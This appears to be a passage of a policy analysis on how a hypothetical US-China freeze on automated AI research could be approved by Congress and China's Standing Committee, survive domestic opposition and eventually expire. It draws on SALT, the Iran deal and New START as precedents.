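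Some senators would object even to a vote in both houses. When the Senate approved treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. But the Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States’ Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress could authorise an executive agreement that substantially changed even an existing arms control treaty. Negotiators who chose approval by both houses would not have to settle whether AI counts as an armament, because that approval would satisfy section 2573 either way.

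### How Congress handled SALT I and the Iran deal

In 1972, Congress approved an interim arms agreement by joint resolution, a measure that becomes law when the president signs it. President Nixon had signed the SALT I agreements on 26 May. He sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the interim agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers, to both houses. The Senate passed the resolution by 88 votes to 2, and Nixon signed it on 30 September.

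Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who objected to the higher Soviet ceilings, used the resolution to influence the next agreement. His amendment, which the Senate adopted 56 to 35, urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. It left the interim agreement unchanged and had no direct legal force. But in 1974 Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal totals of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for the successor agreement, at least partly because of Jackson's demand. A Congress that approved an AI freeze could likewise add its own demands for the permanent deal, and Chinese negotiators would know about them before the talks began.

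Congress had much less control over the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Barack Obama made it as a political commitment, which needed no vote. During the talks, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which applied to any nuclear agreement with Iran, legally binding or not. Obama had to submit the text within five days of reaching an agreement. Congress then had 30 days to review it, or 60 if it arrived during the summer, and Obama could not lift the sanctions Congress had imposed until the review ended.

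Congress could pass a resolution disapproving of the Iran deal, but Obama could veto it, so opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to stop the deal. A treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two short of the 60 needed. The deal went ahead although a majority in each house opposed it.

The review of the Iran nuclear deal gave Congress some power because Obama could not meet US commitments without lifting sanctions. A freeze on AI research would give Congress similar power only if the president needed something from Congress, such as money for inspectors or a law to restrain companies.

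### Whether easy entry means easy exit

The harder routes to approval may not stop a president from leaving an agreement without Congress. A common argument for these routes is that a president can easily leave a deal that was easy to enter, and Trump's withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018 seems to confirm this. But the Constitution doesn't explain how to end a treaty. In the nineteenth century presidents usually shared the decision with Congress, and in the twentieth they increasingly made it alone. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, yet George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking Congress. In 2002 a federal court dismissed a challenge by 32 members of the House.

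In 2018, Justice Department lawyers accepted that when both houses of Congress authorise an international agreement, the authorising law can restrict the president's power to withdraw. In 2020 they took a narrower view of Congress's power over treaties. They concluded that Congress had acted unconstitutionally by requiring 120 days' notice before the United States left the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory. They reasoned that only the president can decide to leave a treaty.

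The law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith think a president's power to leave a treaty would be "much less certain" if Congress had barred withdrawal, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). Such a ban might therefore protect a freeze better than a two-thirds vote, though no court has tested one.

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long different kinds of international agreement last. He took agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 and recorded when each one dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list. He estimated the chance that an agreement would disappear in any given year using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Treaties were less likely to disappear than agreements authorised by both houses, even after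 he controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and how divided the government was. His short summary of the study, published by Cambridge University Press under the same title, likens a treaty to a "pinky promise", the more serious of the two pledges.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. A food-aid agreement that ends on schedule has not failed, but his data count it as a failure. Koremenos's own random sample covers 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which involve the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed term. Part of the gap Nyarko found may therefore reflect what governments use each form for. Her sample is small, though, and it doesn't show that the two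 forms are equally durable.

Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a promise more believable. In the talks on the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while many African producers expected their exports to grow. They could all accept the quotas because they would soon renegotiate them, as they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent, but the countries kept cooperating. The United States and China also disagree about who will be ahead in AI in a few years, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

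Nyarko's result therefore has little bearing on a twelve-month freeze. The electoral calendar matters more, because a freeze that began before 20 January 2028 would end before the next president took office. The sitting president could still withdraw, and none of the four routes reliably prevents that.

### What binds before ratification

While Congress debates a deal, companies could train the models that the deal would forbid. Approval of SALT I's launcher freeze took four months. In that time, a company with only 150,000 H100-equivalents could reach the hypothetical deal's cap on new models six times.

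Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A country can stop applying it by giving notice that it doesn't intend to join. Such arrangements can last for decades. Mulligan reports that a maritime boundary agreement between the United States and Cuba went to the Senate in 1978 and never took permanent effect, but that as of 2023 the two countries were still applying it through a series of two-year executive agreements.

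Article 18 applies without any special arrangement. It bars a country that has signed a treaty subject to ratification from defeating the treaty's object and purpose. A government that let a company train a model far above the agreed cap would probably break this duty, because nobody could reliably undo the result. Letting companies stockpile chips probably would not break it, since they could use the chips for permitted work. A country can easily end the duty by making clear that it won't join the treaty. The Bush administration did this in 2002, when it told the United Nations that the United States would not join the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty the Clinton administration had signed.

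China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though American courts and presidents treat much of it as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. Mulligan cites testimony that the Senate disagrees with the executive branch on important points.

Before the SALT I summit, the American and Soviet delegations used a simpler method, recording an understanding that neither side would do anything the agreements would prohibit while approval was pending. Either side could end this standstill by giving notice that it would not go ahead. This was enough because the two governments owned the missiles, but neither a standstill nor provisional application gives an American president new powers over a private company.

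### Approval in China

In China, the Communist Party leadership would decide whether to join an agreement, and the legal steps would follow. The State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties. A 1990 law requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to ratify political treaties, other important agreements, and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and does most of the legislature's work between the full congress's annual sessions. The State Council can approve less important agreements itself.

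A 2023 Chinese law places foreign relations under the Communist Party's leadership. Xi Jinping heads the Party, the commission that directs its foreign policy, and the commission that commands the armed forces, so he could also order military laboratories to observe a freeze. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress usually meets every two months and almost never rejects what the leadership sends it, so approval could take only weeks.

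The speed makes ratification less informative to Washington. A vote in Congress shows that many politicians outside the administration support the deal, or at least accept it, while a vote in the Standing Committee shows mainly that Xi still wants it. Ratification would still give officials and courts a legal basis for enforcing the deal against Chinese companies.

### Domestic rules for companies

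China's 2023 rules on generative AI would not cover most of the hypothetical deal, because they exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, and the deal mostly concerns work inside companies. The State Council could issue a regulation with caps, inspections and fines, but only the legislature can create a new crime. The government also has informal ways to influence large technology companies, though US officials could not easily tell whether it was using them.

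The United States also has no federal law that clearly allows a president to forbid a training run at home, although export controls can restrict where chips go. Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, that made developers report large runs. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president could refuse to buy AI from companies that exceeded the cap, or ask companies for written pledges to stay under it. Both methods depend on what a company would lose by exceeding the cap, and a company close to automating its own research might decide that continuing was worth more than a government contract.

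A new American law would need to define the covered models and experiments, set penalties, protect whistleblowers and authorise inspections. The Constitution's limits on searches protect companies as well as people. Under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, American officials must obtain a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection. An AI law would need a similar procedure that lets officials obtain a warrant within the seven days the hypothetical deal allows between a first question and a visit.

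The same law should approve the deal's automatic cuts in advance. If each cut needed another vote, opponents in Congress could block it by doing nothing. There are precedents for letting officials adjust a threshold, and Scholefield and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and a vetoed California bill all let an official body do so.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes supplementing the law with AI agents designed to refuse instructions that would break a chosen treaty. It names limits on "uncontrollably rapid automated AI research" as a possible subject for an agreement. The idea partly suits a freeze on such research, because the researchers it would stop are themselves AI agents. But the proposal focuses on agents that governments deploy. A company that controls an agent's training could remove the refusal, so a government would still need to inspect the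 company.

### The route for the invented deal

In the author's illustrative deal, the United States makes an executive agreement that both houses of Congress approve, and China ratifies it through the Standing Committee. None of the deal's terms, including this route, is a real proposal.

- On the day they sign, both governments begin a standstill of up to 120 days. They promise to prevent training runs and experiments that the deal will forbid, as far as their existing powers allow. The companies that signed the White House Accord, and the leading Chinese developers, pledge to observe the same limits.
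- During the standstill, the two sides train and compare the small reference model, so the technical preparations don't add to the delay.
- Congress approves the deal and the rules for companies in a single joint resolution. It covers federal laboratories, authorises the automatic cuts and expires with the freeze.
- China's Standing Committee ratifies the deal and passes the criminal penalties, and the State Council issues the other rules for companies.
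- The twelve months begin when both countries' rules are in force and they have agreed on the reference model's compute. If that hasn't happened by day 120, the standstill ends.

Under the State Department's criteria for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement, a short duration and a need for speed favour an executive agreement, while past practice on arms control and the risk to the whole country favour a treaty. Approval by both houses is a reasonable compromise, because Congress would have to pass a law covering the companies anyway and could approve the agreement in the same vote.

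The main weakness is that Congress may act too slowly. It took 127 days to approve SALT I's launcher freeze, a week longer than this standstill would last, and it didn't have to write any rules for private companies. The administration would need to draft the resolution with congressional leaders before the summit and ask for a guaranteed vote by a fixed date. If Congress still missed the deadline, the president could make a political commitment instead. The freeze would then depend on the companies' pledges, but unlike the company pauses of 2026, it would be matched by a Chinese promise.

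## Opposition within each country and how a deal survives it

Congress might miss a 120-day deadline because it works slowly, or because enough members want the deal to fail. A freeze on automated AI research would have opponents in both capitals and inside the companies, and they could keep attacking it long after the two leaders signed.

### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compares a leader in international talks to someone playing a game at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one table, and the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home sit at the other. The leader's win-set is the range of deals that would win this domestic support, and two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets. Groups can affect the outcome without voting on it, as when a trade union can wreck an austerity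 plan by refusing to cooperate.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on every term of a freeze except how many short-notice inspections each side may make in a year. The United States wants more inspections than China does. Congress would accept no fewer than 8, and the Chinese leadership would accept no more than 16. If the negotiators split the difference, they agree on 12. Now suppose the deal needs a larger majority in Congress, and the extra senators insist on at least 12. The midpoint rises to 14, and the American negotiator gets more inspections because Congress is harder to satisfy.

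The negotiators can only guess how few visits Congress will accept. The last column of the table assumes that the true minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from four visits below their guess to four above it.

| Guess at Congress's minimum | China's maximum | Deals both could approve | Midpoint | Chance that Congress approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 16 visits | 8 to 16 | 12 | 100% |
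| 12 visits | 16 visits | 12 to 16 | 14 | 75% |
| 18 visits | 16 visits | None | None | No deal to approve |

The narrower win-set gets Washington better terms, but with a one-in-four chance that Congress rejects them. Putnam calls such a failure "involuntary defection", because the negotiator means to keep the promise but can't. He points out that it depends on uncertainty, since negotiators who knew what each legislature would accept would never sign a deal that either would reject. A foreign government that doubts American approval will also ask for more in return, which offsets some of Washington's gain from the narrower win-set.

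A negotiator therefore wants the other side to believe that the proposed deal will pass but that anything more generous will not. Jimmy Carter managed this before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany wanted him to lift price controls on American oil. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then privately described his own political problems to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt came to accept that Carter couldn't end the controls at once but could do so by 1981.

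Putnam also finds that the Bonn deal worked because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were asking for. Schmidt's advisers favoured the spending that the Americans demanded, and he "let himself be pushed". An AI deal would also need a faction in each country that welcomes the other's pressure, though it wouldn't need a national consensus.

### Trump and the dispute over chips

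Donald Trump would be both the American negotiator and the deal's most powerful opponent. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that, after refusing in September to put on "brakes", he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump accepted a limit on military AI in Shenzhen, but the limit cost American AI companies nothing, so it is weak evidence that he would accept one that did.

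His officials disagree about selling chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the main test, described in the law firm Katten's guide *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too.

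The rule came out of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Bessent said the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, had been late to restrict exports to the company. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it." Katten reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule that Lutnick's department issued.

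An official's side in this dispute doesn't show whether he would support a freeze. Bessent wanted the tighter rule, but he has also led much of the AI diplomacy with China. After Shenzhen he said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. Trump still defends exports of less advanced chips. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said on the day of the rule, as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

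### Congress and the voters after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. Mesa (2026) writes in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that they will hold at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. On 4 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said the party should begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed.

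Most of the Democratic Party's detailed plans are milder. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes on AI.

Democrats can't impose a freeze on Trump. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that he has vowed to veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or about 35 more representatives and 13 more senators than they have. If Trump brought Congress a deal, united Democrats could approve it in the House without Republican votes, but they would need about six Republicans to end debate in the Senate. The election therefore made it easier for Congress to approve a deal, but didn't give Trump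 a reason to seek approval.

Democrats might also hesitate to give him a diplomatic success while they investigate his administration. The same AP report says his impeachment is "not off the table".

Some Republicans could support limits on AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has proposed making developers liable for harm. Chip controls have wider Republican support, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule. The House had already passed a bill on remote access in January. National Law Review puts chip controls, the policy Beijing most resents, among the AI measures most likely to pass Congress.

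American public opinion favours slowing AI development in general. In an October poll by AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. About eight in ten adults thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

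These polls suggest that a senator could vote for a limited freeze without defying most constituents, but they don't show that voters would support a treaty. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to Chinese inspectors in Texas, and opponents of a treaty would publicize the inspections.

### Companies and their political money

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and then cooperating globally. The evaluators were the only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the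 industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Amodei and Altman could play the role Schmidt's advisers played in Bonn, because a binding limit on their rivals would let them do what they say they want. But they have not yet had to support a specific limit that would require sacrifices. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that nobody knows how much oversight the companies would accept.

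AI industry money went to both sides of the fight over regulation in the midterms. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors, even though OpenAI's chief executive has endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic is an important backer of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

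The spending had little measurable effect. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, who also lost. Most Republicans whom either network backed lost, but so did many others in a bad year for the party.

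Lobbyists could influence a Senate vote on a freeze more easily than a national election, because they would need to sway only a few undecided senators. Putnam also observes that groups that stand to lose heavily from a deal usually have special influence over its approval. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

### Supporters who want more

People who want AI development to stop could join those who want no limits in voting against a partial deal. In 1919, some Americans opposed the Treaty of Versailles because they thought it was too harsh on Germany, and others because they thought it was too lenient. In 1979, three senators who favoured disarmament, Mark Hatfield, George McGovern and William Proxmire, threatened to oppose SALT II because it let both sides build too many weapons.

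A twelve-month freeze with a high compute cap would draw the same complaint. If ten Democratic senators refused to support anything short of a permanent ban, a president would need about 16 Republicans instead of six. MIRI favours a staged approach, so its supporters might accept the freeze as a first step, but probably not if the sponsors presented it as sufficient.

Semafor reports that opponents have already attacked Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan for a longer pause, as the work of "doomers". Its columnist suggests that campaigners would do better to stress the prosperity that safe AI could bring. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it aimed for careful analysis and would probably "tick off a lot of people due to clumsy framing".

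### What is known about China

Far less evidence is available about disagreements within China, because the party leadership settles disputes in private and officials then repeat the decision. After the November chip rule, the Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Those statements describe the government's position but not who argued for it.

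Researchers have made the statements most relevant to a freeze. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This limit is close to the one in the invented deal. Yao is prominent and has advised officials, but nobody outside the leadership knows how much weight it gives his views.

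Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but the following September Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Beijing can overrule such companies. That same month, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip that some had already ordered. Although this episode concerned chips rather than safety, it shows that companies and regulators can want different things.

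The armed forces are the biggest unknown. Putnam notes that a military can have a veto without a democratic vote, as Japan's did over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The government ratified the treaty over the naval staff's strong objections. A nationalist shot the prime minister that November, and by 1936 Japan had left the system of naval limits. Xi Jinping controls the Chinese military much more firmly than Japan's government controlled its own, but no public evidence shows what Chinese commanders think of limits on AI research.

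By Putnam's reasoning, Xi's freedom from domestic pressure makes agreement easier but weakens his bargaining position. An American negotiator can plausibly say that the Senate would reject eight inspections. A Chinese negotiator could claim that the generals would reject twelve, but could point to no public vote, and the Americans couldn't tell whether the claim was true.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Chinese officials see splits inside the Trump administration as the cause of the latest chip curbs, which gives them a reason to preserve their relationship with Trump himself. "Trump is Xi's best option," she said. This fits Putnam's argument that each negotiator benefits when the other is strong enough at home to deliver on a deal. But relying on Trump ties an agreement to a president with about two years left in office.

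### How opponents defeated SALT II

Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It set the ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers that Ford had agreed in 1974, to be lowered to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Carter had already approved a large new missile, the MX, partly to reassure senators who thought the treaty favoured Moscow. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November by only 9 votes to 6.

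Events outside the treaty gave its opponents time. In late summer, American officials disclosed that a Soviet brigade was stationed in Cuba. Soviet troops had been there since 1962, but the Senate delayed its hearings. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December. In January 1980, Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate, and the treaty never came to a vote.

Both countries still kept to most of the treaty's limits. Ronald Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" when he ran for president, but in office he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. His military chiefs feared that the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than the United States could. Reagan gave up the limits in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and that November the United States exceeded one of them by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles.

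The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed SALT II. The treaty's lower ceiling required it to remove about 250 of them, but it never did because the treaty was not ratified. If Congress failed to approve an AI deal, both sides might similarly stay at their existing limits, while the deal's automatic cuts and inspections, which need active cooperation, never began.

Opponents can block a deal without defeating it in a vote. They can deny it money, as Congress did with the reactors for North Korea, or attach a condition the other side can't accept. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement unless developing countries accepted limits too. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. A senator who wanted to stop an AI freeze could demand that Chinese companies hand over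 their model files. The demand would sound like strict verification, and Beijing would refuse it.

Critics can also make the other country wary of a deal by threatening to withdraw from it later. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". The president elected in 2016 did withdraw the United States from the deal. Such a threat has an effect even before anyone carries it out, because a government that expects its partner to withdraw has less reason to make lasting concessions.

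A measure that works against the agreement can do similar damage even when its supporters don't oppose the agreement itself. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, attributed the timing of the November chip rule to the Huang affair. Congress is also close to banning Chinese cars, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. Any of these could give an angry government a reason to stop cooperating on AI.

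### What it took to approve New START

In April 2010, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Obama needed Republican votes, and Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona demanded more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years. The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour.

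Kyl voted against the treaty, but the money did more to persuade Bob Corker and Lamar Alexander, the Republican senators from Tennessee, which has one of the main weapons plants. Both cited modernisation when they voted in favour. This is a clear case of what Putnam calls a side payment, a benefit from outside the deal that wins votes for it. He argues that its value depends on whose vote it changes, so a small concession to a wavering senator can be worth more than a large one spread across the country.

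Obama also had to block amendments. John McCain tried to remove a passage about missile defence from the treaty's preamble, which would have reopened the talks with Russia. The Senate rejected his amendment by 59 votes to 37 and stated its view of missile defence in the resolution of approval, without changing the treaty's text.

Timing mattered as much. Democrats had lost seats in the November elections, and Obama insisted on a vote before the new senators took office. If every senator voted, he needed nine Republican votes in the old Senate and would have needed 14 in the new one.

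### Remedies and what they cost

Concessions made to win support for a deal can undo some of its effect. John Kennedy won over his generals in 1963 by promising more underground nuclear tests, and Jimmy Carter's backing for the MX missile offended senators who wanted disarmament. In an AI deal, the worst concession would be public money for new data centres, because in Gan's model extra chips shorten how long a freeze can hold. Money for cyberdefence, safety research and inspectors would be safer. Republican Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York already wants defenders to use advanced AI to find and fix security flaws.

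Concessions to China are harder to make. Beijing wants better chips, but selling them would lose votes in Congress and increase the computing power that inspectors have to monitor. Washington could more easily promise advance notice before new controls, or guaranteed supplies of the less advanced chips that Trump already wants to sell. The guaranteed supplies might not mean much, since Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they are allowed to buy.

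Early benefits help a deal survive because opponents can point to the losses from a freeze as soon as it begins, while nobody sees a catastrophe that doesn't happen. The three main governments at Bonn could act at different times. Germany and Japan passed their measures more than six months before Carter decided to lift oil controls, and he kept his promise. Rivals that trust each other less should exchange benefits in small steps, as Iran and the six powers did with sanctions relief.

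Legislators who watch the talks are less likely to be surprised by the result. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan group to observe arms talks in Geneva, and three years later it voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty banning medium-range missiles. Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist probably explains more of that margin than the observer group does. Senators also observed the climate talks in Kyoto, but that didn't win Senate support for the agreement. Observers can warn negotiators which terms legislators would reject, but they can't do much to widen the range of terms legislators would accept.

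Governments can't fully insulate a deal from other disputes, as Afghanistan showed, but they can at least avoid making one depend on the other. The Shenzhen meeting is mildly encouraging, because Trump and Xi discussed military AI three days after the chip rule, and Bessent said the spying allegations about Huang's relationship never came up between them.

The best timing for a deal depends on elections. Carter's aides had him delay lifting the last oil controls until after the 1980 election, which made his promise to lift them easier to keep. The best time to approve a freeze is early 2027, when the new Congress will have just taken office and presidential candidates will not yet be competing to sound toughest on China.

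### Whom the invented deal has to win over

The following coalition and terms are the author's illustration and not a real proposal.

| Group | What it could do | What the deal offers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Refuse to negotiate, or withdraw | A halt while the United States leads, ending before he leaves office |
| About six Senate Republicans | Block the vote | Existing chip controls stay, with new money for cyberdefence |
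| Senate Democrats | Add conditions or split | Seats as observers and freedom to pass stricter rules at home |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Lobby in private against what they support in public | The same limits on every rival, including Chinese ones |
| Meta and Leading the Future | Pay for a campaign against approval | Continued sales of existing models and no new licensing system |
| Advocates of a full halt | Join the opponents | A public list of what the freeze doesn't cover |
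| Xi and the Chinese military | Refuse inspections or hide a programme | Equal limits on the Pentagon's laboratories |
| Chinese companies | Move research abroad | Freedom to keep selling AI, and notice of new chip controls |

Trump, Xi and the six or so Republicans have to agree. Meta, Leading the Future and the Chinese companies only have to fail to stop the deal. Four terms are meant to keep the coalition together:

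- Twelve members of Congress, half from each party, follow the talks and receive the joint commission's findings during the freeze.
- The approving resolution pays for a full year of inspections in advance, so a later budget dispute can't stop them. It pays for cyberdefence but not for chips or data centres.
- Each government gives the other two weeks' private notice of new chip or mineral controls. Neither may suspend the freeze because of them.
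- In the first month, the two sides start to exchange warnings about flaws that AI agents have found in widely used software, which helps banks and hospitals in both countries.

The governments aim to sign by the end of March 2027. If both use the full 120 days for approval, the freeze starts in late July 2027 and ends in late July 2028, more than three months before the presidential election.

The offer to Trump is the weakest part of the plan. He expects racing to preserve the American lead, so a halt that only protects that lead gives him little. He might change his mind after another incident like the attack on Hugging Face, or if American intelligence found that China was closer than he thought. Without such a change, six Republican senators and a Democratic majority would have no agreement to approve.

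## Expiry, renewal and withdrawal

If the hypothetical freeze began in late July 2027, it would expire a year later. American and Chinese companies could then resume automated AI research on the same day, with far more chips than they had when they stopped. Even long before that day, a government that expects to do well after expiry has little reason to hurry talks on a successor agreement.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

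Most proposals for limiting AI assume that the limits will end one day, but few explain what would end them. Finke tries to fill this gap by imagining an agreement in which China and the NATO countries cap training compute and later raise the cap in steps. He calls any condition that, once met, loosens or ends the agreed limits a relaxation condition. He looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, but none defines a success that would end the treaty. They mainly set rules for countries that want to leave early.

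Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria. He gives most weight to accuracy, which is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, and then to sovereignty, which means that each country keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind. The other two are verifiability, which means that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the condition has been met, and precedent, which means that a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty. Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. For example, everyone can agree that a five-year term has ended, but AI may be no safer by then.

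He then rates seven kinds of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits have no planned end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
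| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own rough judgements. For example, he rates the precedent for having no condition at all as "medium" in his table but calls it low in the text.

Preparedness scores highest on accuracy because it concerns the danger directly. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. A council of experts could decide when progress is sufficient, but a government might disagree with the council about which risks matter most. The parties could set a test instead. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the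 challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had loosened a cap after the first result would have acted too early.

It would be easier to check whether AI had caused any serious incidents. But models that do no harm under the cap might still be dangerous above it, and anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A single global AI project would let governments control the pace of development themselves. But if the deal required a particular country to join the project before the limits could end, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

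Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what would make further development safe enough, considering the risks of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties can't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He borrows the idea from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Finke's agreement would set limits first and use the research to decide how they end.

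A lot therefore depends on the decision in the fifth year. A country that wants to escape the cap can reject the organisation's proposals and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could approve the next phase, but that doesn't help when the deal has only two parties.

### Four months' notice

Under Finke's plan, a country could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He bases the figure on how long it takes to build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a site for them. The signatories need to be free to respond before the site is finished. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four, so Finke chooses four. That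 is short but not extreme, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements.

The calculation works only if the signatories notice the building site almost at once. If satellites revealed it halfway through a four-month build, a country that gave notice that day would have to observe the cap for two months after the rival's data centre opened. A shorter notice period would shorten those two months but give the country's treaty partners less warning.

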